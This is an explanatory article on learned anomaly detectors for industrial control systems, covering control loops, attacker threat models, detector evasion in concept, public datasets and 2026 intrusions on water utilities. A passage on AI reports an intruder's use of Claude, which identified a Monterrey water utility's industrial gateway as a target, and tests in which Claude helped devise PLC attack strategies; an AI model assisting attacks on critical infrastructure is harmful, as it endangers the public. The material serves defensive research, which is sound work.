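# Model-free anomaly detection for industrial control systems: how it learns normal behaviour, what attackers it assumes and where it fails

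## Industrial control systems and detectors trained on normal data

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, networks, sensors and actuators that runs a physical process such as water treatment or electricity generation. An attacker who gets into one can overflow a tank or wreck a machine. The process still obeys physical laws during an attack, so tampering can show up in the plant's measurements. If an operator opens an intake valve and the water level does not rise, something is wrong with the controller, the valve or the sensor. An anomaly detector looks for such mismatches by comparing new measurements with a description of normal operation. It raises an alarm when they do not fit, whether the cause is an attack or a worn-out part.

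Model-free detectors learn what is normal only from the plant's past readings. They fit a statistical or machine-learning model to those readings instead of using equations for the pumps, pipes and tanks.

### From the sensor to the historian

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the control loop as the basic unit of industrial control systems in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller, which is often a small computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC). The controller computes a command from that value and a target, the set point, and sends the command to an actuator such as a valve, pump or motor. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures the result, and the loop repeats. Each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

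One such loop runs at SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a research plant that purifies water in six stages. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) explains that when the pH rises above 7.05, the PLC switches on a pump that doses the water with hydrochloric acid, and it switches the pump off when the pH falls below 6.95. The pH responds to the acid with a delay, so it swings widely even when everything works. A detector for this loop has to accept those swings as normal.

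A supervisory system, called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), oversees the control loops. Its control server polls the field equipment at set intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and can send new set points. Operators monitor the plant on screens connected to the same network as the control server. The historian, another server on that network, stores sensor readings and actuator states over time.

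Engineers commonly sort this equipment by the Purdue model, which divides a plant's devices and networks into levels. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies applied the Purdue levels to AI in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

| Purdue level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
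| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of training data |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models, for example for local anomaly detection |
| 2 | SCADA and operator screens | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Historian and site-wide systems | Predicting maintenance needs from stored data |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Analysing plant data together with office data, including threat detection |

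A detector could in principle take its data from any of the lower levels. In the example system in *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020), the PLC sends its readings to the SCADA server, and the detector analyses the data that arrives there. Collecting data at this supervisory level is convenient because its network switches typically have mirror ports, which copy passing traffic to a monitoring device, and the values are fairly easy to extract.

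The network between the PLC and its sensors is harder to read. At SWaT, Urbina and colleagues found raw numbers without units, in a vendor's format with no public specification, and had to work out the message structure from captured packets and the plant's electrical drawings. But sensor values crossed that network about every 80 milliseconds, far more often than a server polling every few seconds would collect them. A detector placed there also does not depend on the PLC to pass on readings unaltered, as a detector at the supervisory level does.

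### Process data and network traffic

Detectors can monitor network traffic and process data. Network traffic shows which machine contacted which, by what protocol and how often. Process data are values such as levels, flows, temperatures and pump states.

In *Securing Manufacturing ICS*, a demonstration on two laboratory systems, NIST compared three types of product. Scenarios for the network-based products included an unauthorised device joining the network. Scenarios for the product that read the historian included a failed door sensor and a temperature above its limit. The third type relied partly on software agents on individual machines. One of the two systems simulated the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant model that control researchers use as a standard test problem. The historian recorded all 41 of its sensors and 12 actuators, so one moment of its process data is a row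 of 53 numbers.

Control networks carry more regular traffic than office networks, which makes odd packets easier to spot. But Urbina and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls a sensor or a PLC can send a false value, such as a wrong water level, in a packet with a normal address and protocol. Detectors that examine the values therefore form a separate category. *IPAL* (2021), which proposes a way to run industrial intrusion detectors independently of any one protocol, calls them "process state-aware".

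### Model-based and model-free detectors

Erba and Tippenhauer divide detectors that use process data into model-based and model-free. A model-based detector treats the process as a white box and uses equations for it that engineers supply. A model-free detector treats the process as a black box and fits a model to recorded data.

The usual equations for a model-based detector are the state-space form:

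xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ

yₖ = C xₖ + D uₖ

The state xₖ contains the quantities that describe the process at time step k, including any that no sensor measures. The control input uₖ contains the controller's commands, and yₖ contains the sensor readings. The first equation gives the next state from the current state and control input. The second gives the readings from the state.

The capital letters are matrices of fixed coefficients. A determines how the present state affects the next one, and B determines how strongly each command changes the next state. C converts the state into readings. D represents any immediate effect of a command on a reading, and is usually zero because physical systems take time to respond. Practical versions add a noise term to each equation, one for random disturbances in the process and one for sensor error.

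A water tank makes this concrete. Its base is 10 square metres, water flows in at 5 cubic metres an hour and out at 3, so the tank gains 2 cubic metres an hour and the level should rise by 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 metres an hour. Urbina and colleagues used the same mass balance for a tank at SWaT:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (inflow − outflow) ÷ area

In state-space terms, the state is a single number, the level h, and the control input is the pair of flows, which the PLC sets by opening the valve and running the pump. A is 1 because the water already in the tank stays there. With steps of one hour, B is the pair (0.1, −0.1). C is 1 because the sensor measures the level directly, and D is 0. From a level of 2 metres, the equation gives a level of 2 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 2.2 metres an hour later.

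Few processes are this simple. The pH loop at SWaT is nonlinear, and Urbina and colleagues approximated it with a linear model and a delay. In their model, the pH falls by 0.1 per time step, starting 35 steps after the acid pump switches on, and rises by 0.1 per step, starting 20 steps after it switches off. They obtained these figures by observing the plant, which is already a step towards learning the model from data. System identification goes further and estimates the coefficients of A, B and C from recorded commands and readings. Erba and Tippenhauer list it among the model-free techniques, along with machine learning and data mining. The resulting model may still have exactly the form of the equations above, so model-based and model-free techniques differ in how the coefficients are obtained.

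A model-based detector thus needs access to the control commands and correct equations, which someone has to work out for each plant. At every step, it predicts the sensor readings from the equations, the commands and past readings, as in *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021). Urbina and colleagues found that models using both commands and readings outperform models using readings alone, but noted that such models may be impossible to build without cooperation from the plant's designers and operators. Without that cooperation, they could still fit a model to several correlated sensors, which outperformed earlier models of a single signal.

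A process invariant is a relation between channels that should always hold, for example that the volume entering a tank minus the volume leaving equals the change in storage. According to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), early methods derived invariants by hand from design schematics, and later ones extracted them automatically from attack-free SCADA records. Both approaches can cover only what the plant measures. In an audit by Cho and colleagues, automatically extracted invariants flagged 13 to 16 of the 36 physical attacks in the SWaT record.

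A model-free detector needs little more than a long, clean record of normal operation. Erba and Tippenhauer list less engineering effort and greater generality as its advantages. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, adds that learned models can capture nonlinear behaviour and patterns over time that older statistical projections miss. For a plant with decades-old equipment and no usable equations for its process, a model-free detector may be the only practical option.

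A model-free detector fitted to one process performs worse on another, so each plant has to retrain and requalify its own. CISA and its partners warn that accuracy can also fall within a single plant when production changes, a problem called drift. Urbina and colleagues make the more basic objection that clustering, a model-free technique that groups readings, matches the real physics less closely than a model of the dynamics does, especially when the plant is away from its steady state.

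### Spatial, temporal and statistical consistency

All these detectors check readings for some kind of consistency. Erba and Tippenhauer distinguish three such properties, and the tank illustrates each.

Spatial consistency is agreement between different sensors and actuators at the same time. If the inlet valve reports that it is closed while the inflow meter reads 5 cubic metres an hour, they contradict each other. Similarly, if 5 cubic metres an hour flow in and 3 flow out, the level in an intact tank cannot fall, so a falling level reading is inconsistent even if the level, inflow and outflow readings each look normal on their own. In the state-space equations, C and D determine how readings taken at the same moment relate to one another.

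Temporal consistency is agreement between a reading and the readings that came before it. If the level sensor shows 2.0 metres and then 2.5 metres a minute later, both values may be common in this tank, but the jump would take 5 cubic metres of water in a minute, or 300 an hour, which is sixty times the actual inflow. A and B govern this property because they determine how one state follows from another. The expected rise of 0.2 metres an hour involves both properties, because the flows come from other channels and a rise is visible only across successive level readings.

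A signal is statistically consistent if its mean, spread and noise match those seen in normal operation. Suppose level readings normally scatter by about 5 millimetres around the true level. A signal that climbs at the correct 0.2 metres an hour but scatters by 20 millimetres, or not at all, fits the flows and its own past but not the sensor's normal noise. Measurement error depends on the hardware, so some detectors use it as a fingerprint for each device. Sensors change with age, so a detector will raise false alarms if its stored statistics are out of date.

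PASAD (Process-Aware Stealthy-Attack Detection), which Aoudi and colleagues introduced in 2018, checks each sensor separately for consistency over time. It therefore cannot detect a mismatch between the flow meter readings and the level.

### The steps all these detectors share

The developer first fits a model offline to a record of normal operation. Public datasets usually have two parts, one recorded in normal conditions for training and one interrupted by attacks for testing.

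Once trained, the model produces an expected value for each new reading. A predictive model forecasts the reading from earlier ones, while a reconstructive model compresses the current readings into a few numbers and rebuilds them from those. Because a reconstructive model has been fitted only to normal combinations of readings, it tends to rebuild unusual ones badly. Principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising correlated measurements in a few dimensions, and the neural networks called autoencoders are both reconstructive models.

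The residual is the reported value minus the expected value. If the model expects the tank level to be 2.20 metres and the sensor reports 2.05, the residual is −0.15 metres. Whether that is unusual depends on how large residuals are in normal operation. It is very large if they normally stay within 0.01 metres, but unremarkable if they often reach 0.2 because the tank's outflow meter is inaccurate. The statistics of past residuals are called the normal reference. The detector turns the residuals into an anomaly score, either from the current moment alone or by accumulating them over time, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

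PASAD follows a shortened version of these steps. According to *CASAD* (2019), an offline phase extracts the regular pattern of one sensor's signal, and the training data form a cluster of points around a centre. Online, PASAD combines each new reading with the ones just before it into a point, and the point's distance from the centre is the score. PASAD makes no separate forecast because this distance serves as both residual and score. The threshold is the largest distance in training. When the *IPAL* team reimplemented PASAD on their own framework and ran it on Tennessee Eastman data, the threshold was about 0.065, as in the original, and both versions raised the alarm at the same time, after about 3.6 hours.

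### Origins

Most of these methods are older than the concern with attackers. By 2016, control engineers had been using residuals to find broken equipment for more than forty years. Blakely dates the statistical counterpart in the process industries to the early 1990s. It fits a low-dimensional model to data from a reference period, then measures how far new observations depart from it. Both methods assumed that faults were accidental.

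Work on the power grid exposed the weakness of that assumption. In 2009 Liu and colleagues showed that false readings could pass the checks that grid operators use to discard bad measurements. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, altered the speed of centrifuges in Iran while a compromised PLC reported normal operation to the control centre. In 2011 Cárdenas and colleagues tested attack detection on a model of a chemical process. In its literature review, *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* describes this work as a step from fault detection to present-day detectors. In 2014 Hadziosmanovic and colleagues used traffic in Modbus, a common industrial protocol, recorded at a working plant. They fitted a separate model to each variable and noticed that several variables behaved almost identically.

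The survey by Urbina and colleagues, which NIST published in 2016, brought together work by control theorists, power engineers and security researchers, who had been studying the same problem with little reference to one another. It compared their papers by the model of the process, the test that raises the alarm, the measure of success and the devices that the detector has to trust. Most papers used tests that considered each moment in isolation, there was no common measure of success, and no one had validated a detector on simulations, a testbed and real plant data together. Most papers also did not specify precisely which devices were assumed to be beyond the attacker's reach.

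## What the attacker is assumed to control and know

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can reach, change and know. Without one, a detection result is hard to interpret, because the same detector may catch every attacker who sends random values and miss every attacker who knows its alarm threshold. Urbina and colleagues pair the threat model with a trust model, a list of the devices that must work and report correctly for the detector to notice an attack.

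Lists of trust assumptions are easy to get wrong. McLaughlin designed C2, a system that stops unsafe commands before they reach an actuator, and wrote that it prevents harm from false data. Urbina and colleagues pointed out that false sensor readings would defeat it. C2 also depends on actuators carrying out their commands, which McLaughlin had not listed as an assumption.

The threat model for a detector that learns from process data has to specify where false data enter, how many channels the attacker can alter, what the attacker knows about the process and the detector, and whether the attacker can tamper with the training data.

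### Where false data enter

An attacker can insert false data between a sensor and the PLC. If a tank is nearly full but the level reading that reaches the PLC is far too low, the PLC keeps the inlet valve open and the tank overflows, although nobody has tampered with the valve or the PLC's program. Hau and colleagues (2019), whose detector Erba and Tippenhauer review, consider both an attacker who provokes a response to a condition that does not exist and one who hides a real condition to prevent a response.

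False data can also enter after the PLC, on the way to the SCADA server and the historian. The PLC still has the true level and controls the tank correctly, so the false value does no physical damage by itself. An attacker would use it to hide a disturbance with another cause, such as a pump running when it should be off. Erba and Tippenhauer assume an attacker of this kind, who alters readings on their way to the detector during a disturbance. They do not specify what caused the disturbance, which could even be a natural fault.

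The entry point also affects how much evidence the detector has. If only the level reading is false, the flow readings still contradict it. But the level and inflow readings often travel over the same connection after the PLC, so an attacker there may be able to alter both so that they agree.

Attackers can also interfere with actuators. Urbina and colleagues write the controller's command as u and the action the actuator carries out as v. In normal operation the two are equal. A detector receives u and the sensor readings but never v, so a wrong action shows up only through its effect on the readings. Actuator attacks include physical tampering. Amin and colleagues studied thieves who take water from a distribution system while compromised sensors mask the loss, and Urbina and colleagues treat the theft as an extra actuator that the attacker installed.

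A compromised PLC combines these possibilities by sending harmful commands while reporting normal values, as in the Stuxnet attack. A detector that reads the historian can then reveal the attack only if other, trustworthy PLCs measure related parts of the process. Large plants may have such PLCs. At one US water facility, Urbina and colleagues recorded the traffic of more than 100 PLCs and proposed comparing their reports to find one that disagrees with the rest.

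They recommend also placing a monitor between the PLCs and their sensors and actuators. What such a monitor can detect depends on which devices remain trustworthy:

| Trustworthy devices | Can the monitor detect the attack? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PLC and sensors | Yes | The readings show the effect of wrong actions |
| PLC and actuators | Yes | The false readings do not fit the commands |
| Sensors and actuators | Yes | The PLC's commands do not fit the readings |
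| Sensors only | Yes, with rare exceptions | The readings still show the effects |
| Actuators only | No | False readings make harmful commands look justified |
| PLC only | No | False readings can hide wrong actions |

The rare exceptions are zero-dynamics attacks, in which false actuator actions change the hidden state of the process without affecting any sensor reading. They work only in plants with particular physics, and the attacker must follow a fixed course of action, which makes it hard to steer the process to a chosen outcome. Urbina and colleagues expect that most real systems are not vulnerable.

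Many papers omit the monitor's location. Hadziosmanovic and colleagues, for instance, did not make clear where they recorded their Modbus traffic, and Urbina and colleagues think it was probably the supervisory network. Most of the dozens of papers that Urbina and colleagues surveyed assume the attacker can falsify sensor readings, and only a handful assume the attacker can take over a controller.

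### How many channels the attacker reaches

Erba and Tippenhauer explain why this number matters using the example of a security camera in a public square. An attacker can replace the camera's picture with an old recording, but anyone who can see the weather from elsewhere may notice that the recording shows sunshine while it is raining. Similarly, a false level reading has to agree with every flow meter the attacker cannot reach.

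At the other extreme, the attacker can reach everything. Urbina and colleagues conclude that a detector can do nothing if the attacker controls enough of the sensors and actuators. The false readings can then always describe a process that is behaving as the controller intended, so no amount of training data helps.

According to Erba and Tippenhauer, the model-based detector for autonomous vehicles by Quinonez and colleagues (2020) needs at least one sensor and actuator pair that reports true data, and attacks on all sensors and actuators are explicitly out of scope. An owner can check this condition against the system's actual wiring. Most of the model-free papers that Erba and Tippenhauer review give no comparable minimum.

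Different threat models can also lead studies to opposite conclusions. Quinonez and colleagues rely on an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating the state of a nonlinear system from noisy readings. Another group examined how well the same filter withstands false sensor data and reached a different conclusion. Erba and Tippenhauer attribute the disagreement to the different attackers the two groups assumed.

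### What the attacker knows

The least informed attacker in the literature knows almost nothing. In the evaluation of SRID, a detector for a simulated boiler, the attacker sends arbitrary values within a sensor's valid range. Urbina and colleagues object that this attacker behaves exactly like a random fault. A high detection rate against random values is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch a deliberate attack.

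Urbina and colleagues assume an attacker who has full knowledge of the detector and keeps its anomaly score just below the threshold. Recall against such an attacker is zero by definition, so they measure how far the attacker can push the process within a fixed time without causing an alarm. Designers can then compare detectors by the damage each would allow.

Other published detectors fall between these extremes. PASAD's designers, Aoudi, Iturbe and Almgren, in *Truth Will Out* (2018), had in mind strategic attackers who try to keep their changes within a signal's normal noise. Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on simulated SWaT data, some from the normal PLC programs and some from programs that they had altered at random. Ahmed and colleagues (2018) identify each sensor by its noise. Feng and colleagues (2019) extract invariants automatically from recorded data, and Hau and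 colleagues check the correlations between readings in sparse wireless sensor networks. Erba and Tippenhauer compared the attackers these papers assume:

| Paper | What the attacker can change | Stated knowledge, aim or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Urbina and colleagues, 2016 | A sensor or an actuator | Knows the physical model, the statistical test and the thresholds |
| Aoudi and colleagues, 2018 | Process data | Uses models of the system; stays within the noise |
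| Chen and colleagues, 2018 | Readings and commands in transit; PLC programs | Uses models of the system; changes programs at random |
| Ahmed and colleagues, 2018 | Readings in transit | Knows the system's equations, its inputs and outputs, and the detection procedure |
| Feng and colleagues, 2019 | Readings and actuators | Is an insider who knows the process and its communications |
| Hau and colleagues, 2019 | Readings | Wants to provoke a wrong response or prevent a right one |
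| Quinonez and colleagues, 2020 (model-based) | Sensors and actuators | Must leave at least one pair truthful |

The attackers in Urbina and Ahmed know how the detector works, and Urbina's also knows its thresholds. Feng's insider knows the plant. Chen's random program changes require much less understanding. The classifier learns from the effects of these changes, so the threat model is built into its training data, and it may classify an attack unlike them as normal.

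A detector designed against a well-informed attacker can still fail against a poorly informed one. Erba and Tippenhauer tested four published detectors against an attacker who can observe the plant's readings and alter those that reach the detector, but who knows neither the physics of the process nor the thresholds. Three of the four were vulnerable. Assuming a strong attacker does not help if the designer tests the detector on only a few kinds of false data. Because this attacker needs access to the readings but no knowledge of the process, a plant cannot rely on the complexity of its process to protect the detector.

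None of the attackers in their review alters the detector's training data. The review therefore leaves out an intruder who is already active while the plant records its normal operation, and whose effects the detector would learn as normal.

### Intrusions in 2026

Several of these assumptions can now be compared with real events. On 7 April 2026 US agencies published a joint advisory, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and updated it on 22 July. It describes a group that had been disrupting PLCs since at least March in government facilities, water and wastewater systems, and the energy sector. The intruders changed the logic in the controllers and manipulated the data on operators' screens. In a few cases this disrupted operations and caused financial loss.

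The changes also disabled alarm and shutdown logic, so equipment could enter unsafe conditions without warning the operators. At one site, the altered program left other functions working but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

These intruders controlled PLCs, which few papers in the 2016 survey assumed an attacker could do. They also changed what operators saw, as Erba and Tippenhauer's attacker changes what a detector receives. A detector on a separate machine keeps working when someone disables the PLC's alarms. But if it takes its readings from the same PLC, or from a server that stores the altered values, it may be checking false data.

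However, altering a display is a different task from deceiving a detector. A person may overlook a slightly wrong level but would easily notice some of the false signals that the detectors in Erba and Tippenhauer's study accepted. The US cases are evidence that attackers falsify process information in practice, but weaker evidence that they already design false data to get past learned detectors.

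Similar activity had begun in November 2023, when CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, compromised at least 75 devices. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 found that the group put slogans on operators' screens in 2023 but later rewrote control logic and showed operators false values, which help to hide an intrusion.

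Attribution is less certain for some of the later attacks. In July 2026, after a series of hacks in Minnesota, CISA sent water utilities a memo urging them to take exposed systems down. The memo mentioned Iran but presented no direct evidence that it was responsible (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*). Attackers targeted more than 100 US water systems that month, and the consequences included boil-water notices and a return to manual operation (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*). The reports left the attackers' identity uncertain. For a detector's threat model, their identity matters less than their access, which extended to controllers at many small utilities, not only at a few strategic sites.

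### AI and the expertise an attacker needs

To damage a plant, an attacker must reach a controller and know which changes will break the equipment. In the second quarter of 2026, Kaspersky's industrial security team reviewed roughly forty incidents at industrial organisations, and only a handful affected machinery. Help Net Security's August 2026 report on the review, *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, attributes the difference to knowledge of the industrial process.

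In one case from the report, an intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. In another, malware called ZionSiphon targeted Israeli water treatment and desalination plants but deleted itself because of a coding error, and its developers had never finished the part meant to change the process.

Expert attackers have existed for a long time. The same report describes fast16, a sabotage program with components from 2005, which altered the results of engineering simulations without leaving any sign that something was wrong. It altered only particular calculations, which suggests that its developers understood the engineering very well. It also falsified data that a detector monitoring sensor readings would never examine.

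AI models may make such expertise easier to obtain. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder used AI models in attacks on nine Mexican government entities. Dragos, an industrial security company, investigated the attack on one of them, the water utility in Monterrey. The intruder was looking for data to steal until learning that the network had a connection to industrial equipment. Anthropic's model Claude had identified the utility's industrial gateway as a valuable target. The attempt to get through the gateway failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder saw anything on the other side.

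The model recognised an industrial gateway, which takes knowledge of networks, but the intruder still had no description of the pumps, tanks or safe limits behind it. Help Net Security therefore overstates the case when it argues that the model supplied exactly the knowledge attackers usually lack. The model did, however, turn a search for data into an attempted attack on a water plant.

*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report of tests in which Claude could help attackers develop strategies against PLCs that water utilities and other industries use. This brings AI help closer to the process, because PLCs run the control logic. But an attacker who knows how to attack a type of PLC may still not know what a particular plant does with it. Kaspersky's researchers expect that gap to shrink, because they think industrial companies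 are putting their operational problems to public AI models and attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that accumulates there.

Detector designers have to distinguish the knowledge an attacker needs to cause damage from the knowledge needed to hide it. Erba and Tippenhauer showed in 2020 that an attacker with access to the readings could evade several detectors without understanding the process, so an attacker's ignorance of the process was already poor protection against concealment. It gave more protection against damage, which AI assistance could erode.

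A plant may run the same detector for years. If the detector's threat model assumes that attackers cannot understand the process, the owner has to predict how quickly that understanding will spread. Assuming that attackers cannot reach one sensor and actuator pair, for example, is more dependable, because the owner can inspect and protect that pair.

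## Collecting and cleaning a record of normal operation

A plant owner can take a record of normal operation from the plant's historian. Researchers seldom have access to such records because operators treat process data as commercially sensitive, so most published results come from a few public datasets.

| Dataset | Origin | Channels | Interval | Normal record | Attacks or faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
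| SWaT (2015) | Research plant, water treatment | 51 | 1 second | 7 days | 36 attacks in 4 days |
| WADI (2017) | Research plant, water distribution | 123 | 1 second | 14 days | 15 attacks in 2 days |
| HAI (2023 version) | Real equipment linked to a simulator | 86 | 1 second | 249 hours | 52 attacks in 79 hours |
| BATADAL | Simulated water network | 43 | 1 hour | 365 days | 14 attacks in two further sets |
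| Tennessee Eastman | Simulated chemical plant | 52 or 53 | 3 minutes | 25 hours | 20 or more faults, 48 hours each |

### Where the public datasets come from

SWaT is the most familiar of these datasets. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate industrial intrusion detectors, found that SWaT and one other dataset account for most uses. For *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (2017), Goh, Adepu and colleagues emptied all the tanks, started the plant and ran it without a break for 11 days. They left it undisturbed for the first seven days and attacked it during the last four. Of these attacks, 26 each targeted a single point in a single stage.

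The labels come from the team's log, which records when each attack started and ended but not when the plant returned to normal. After one 12-minute attack on the first tank's level reading, the level took nearly two hours to settle, and the labels mark that recovery as normal operation.

Published descriptions of SWaT disagree on the number of attacks and on how many channels are sensors. Goh and colleagues report 36 attacks, but *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, a web page from iTrust, the research centre that distributes the data, lists 41. Papers agree on 51 channels, but Erba and Tippenhauer count 24 sensors and 27 actuators, while *DAICS* (2020), which proposes a deep-learning detector, counts 25 and 26. The sensor counts probably differ because the original paper's table classes one level sensor as an actuator.

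The normal week also comes in two versions. Version 0 opens with 30 minutes in which a tank was draining, and version 1 omits them. *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1,800 fewer rows than the original 946,722, which matches those 30 minutes at one row a second.

WADI (Water Distribution) is a second testbed at the same centre and can take in SWaT's treated water. Published counts of its channels and attacks differ. iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* lists 123 channels and 15 attacks, while Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, count 126 channels and 16 attacks. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* gives 127 channels, and Turrin, Erba and colleagues (2020), in *A Statistical Analysis Framework for ICS Process Datasets*,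 give 103.

In 2019 iTrust removed periods when the WADI plant was unstable, which cut the data by about 35%. Results on the original and reduced versions are therefore not comparable. According to dataset notes mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, the training record also has a gap of about 73 hours. A developer who treats the rows as continuous will join readings taken three days apart.

HAI comes from an institute affiliated with ETRI, a South Korean research organisation. The institute's engineers connected a boiler, a turbine and a water-treatment rig through a power-station simulator that exchanges signals with the real controllers. icsdataset's *HAI (HIL-based Augmented ICS) Security Dataset* (2020) lists four versions, which grew from 59 to 86 channels. By comparing baseline scores from two competitions, the makers estimate that attacks in the 2022 version are about four times harder to detect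 than those in the 2021 version. A score on HAI therefore means little unless the version is given. Woo and colleagues report 50 attacks in data whose length matches the 2023 version, but the makers count 52 in that version.

The BATADAL dataset was made for a competition. In *The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (2018), Taormina, Galelli and colleagues simulated C-Town, a water network based on a real one, with seven tanks, 11 pumps and nine PLCs. In some attacks the simulated intruder also hides the effects from the SCADA system, which SWaT's attackers usually did not do. But Kravchik and Shabtai noticed that after an attack meant to make a tank overflow, the readings return to their usual cycle at once, although a real tank would need time to drain the excess water.

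The Tennessee Eastman files contain faults, such as a sticking valve or a slow change in reaction speed, so they test whether a detector detects a disturbance, not whether it withstands false data. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) uses 53 variables and 20 faults, while *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) uses 52 variables and 21 faults. The training record has only 500 rows, compared with nearly half a million for SWaT. The 19 measurements of chemical composition also lag behind the other channels, with delays of 6 to 15 minutes in the data that Wen, Liu and Lv (2019) published for *Dynamic Reconstruction Based Representation Learning*.

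### Choosing channels and scaling them

A model learns nothing from a channel that never changes. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, removed seven such channels from SWaT and kept 44. According to Goh and colleagues' equipment list, the seven were constant because five belong to backup pumps, one to a pump that the team did not use during the recording, and one to equipment not yet in service. However, if a backup pump's channel is removed, the detector will not register an attacker switching that pump on.

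Kravchik and Shabtai also remove channels whose behaviour differs between two periods. The standard comparison is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic. If F(x) is the share of readings at or below x, the statistic is the largest gap between the two periods:

K-S = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

This statistic is too sensitive for a very steady channel. If a reading stays at 0.50 in one period and at 0.51 in the next, the statistic reaches its maximum of 1. Kravchik and Shabtai therefore use the area between the two curves, which is only 0.01 in this example. They found large differences in many SWaT channels and dropped 12 unstable channels from WADI.

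They recommend comparing the training data with the test data if both are available. This lets the test data influence the design, which makes the results look better than they should. A plant has no test data from the future, and for that case they suggest comparing the first half of the training record with the second.

Scaling puts channels with different units on a common range, because otherwise a level in millimetres would outweigh a flow in cubic metres an hour in any method that measures distances. Ozbek and colleagues use min-max scaling:

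scaled value = (reading − training minimum) ÷ (training maximum − training minimum)

If a tank's level stays between 0.5 and 2.5 metres in the training record, min-max scaling turns a reading of 2.0 into 0.75. An attack that raises the level to 2.9 gives 1.2, which is outside the range of 0 to 1. If the developer takes the maximum from the whole dataset, including the attack days, information from the test period leaks into training. The 2.9 reading then becomes 1.0, and no reading falls outside the range.

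### Covering every operating mode

A model treats whatever is missing from the record as abnormal. Kravchik and Shabtai therefore require the training data to contain every plant state and every transition between states that will occur later.

Turrin and colleagues checked how far the public datasets meet this condition. They defined a state as one combination of actuator settings. The share of states in the test record that also occur in training was 97% for BATADAL, 83% for WADI and 53% for SWaT. Attacks may have caused some of the new states, but the team also compared the distributions of individual sensors after removing the attack rows. The training and test distributions matched for only 6 of SWaT's 25 sensors, compared with 69 of 84 in WADI and 30 of 31 in BATADAL. A detector trained on SWaT's normal week will therefore receive many harmless readings unlike those it was trained on.

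More recordings of the same plant do not necessarily help. iTrust's *Summary of available datasets* lists SWaT releases up to March 2026, but Turrin and colleagues found almost no states in common between the week of normal operation recorded in 2015 and the recordings from 2017 to 2020. One likely reason is that the plant's operators had added a new code for actuator states.

In the Tennessee Eastman process, the operating mode depends on the product. *Extended Tennessee Eastman Reference Data* covers 28 faults in six modes, with 500 simulations of each fault. According to *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), one mode makes equal masses of two products and another makes them in a ratio of 90 to 10, with different flows, pressures and temperatures. A detector trained in one mode may not work in another, according to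 *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025). A single model trained on all modes may accept a reading that is wrong for the present mode because it is normal in another. To address this, Woo and colleagues learn separate normal ranges for each combination of actuator settings.

Start-up is also an operating mode. SWaT's first tank took about five hours to fill, and the tanks in stages 3 and 4 took about six. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) follows earlier studies in deleting the first 21,600 rows, or six hours. According to the notes on Ecosyste.ms, researchers often skip only the first 1,800 seconds, which leaves most of the filling in the training data. The longer cut gives a cleaner record of steady operation, but a detector trained on it has no start-up data to compare with the next start-up.

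### Choosing the window and splitting by time

Many detectors take a window of consecutive rows as input. Ozbek and colleagues and Woo and colleagues both use 30 rows. At SWaT's original rate of one row per second, 30 rows cover half a minute, but they cover five minutes if the data is first reduced to one median every 10 seconds, as *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* does. Kravchik and Shabtai sampled SWaT every five seconds, which reduces the amount of data and the risk of overfitting. But taking medians smooths out the sensor noise that a test of statistical consistency depends on.

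The window also has to be long enough to contain a cause and its effect. Urbina and colleagues' model of the pH loop, for example, has a delay of 35 steps, which does not fit into a window of 30 such steps. Ozbek and colleagues tested 216 configurations of their sequence model. A 30-row window was not the best single change, but the combination of a 30-row window and a 256-unit network ranked first.

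Developers need to keep some data out of training for choosing settings and for the final test. Drawing these rows at random is a poor way to do this because neighbouring rows are nearly identical. A tank level that rises by 0.2 metres an hour, for example, changes by about 0.06 millimetres a second. A random draw therefore puts near-copies of training rows in the test set. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of the field's data, identifies this as a recurring weakness that can raise scores substantially, and the effect grows with window length. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) still splits SWaT to preserve the share of attack rows instead of their order in time.

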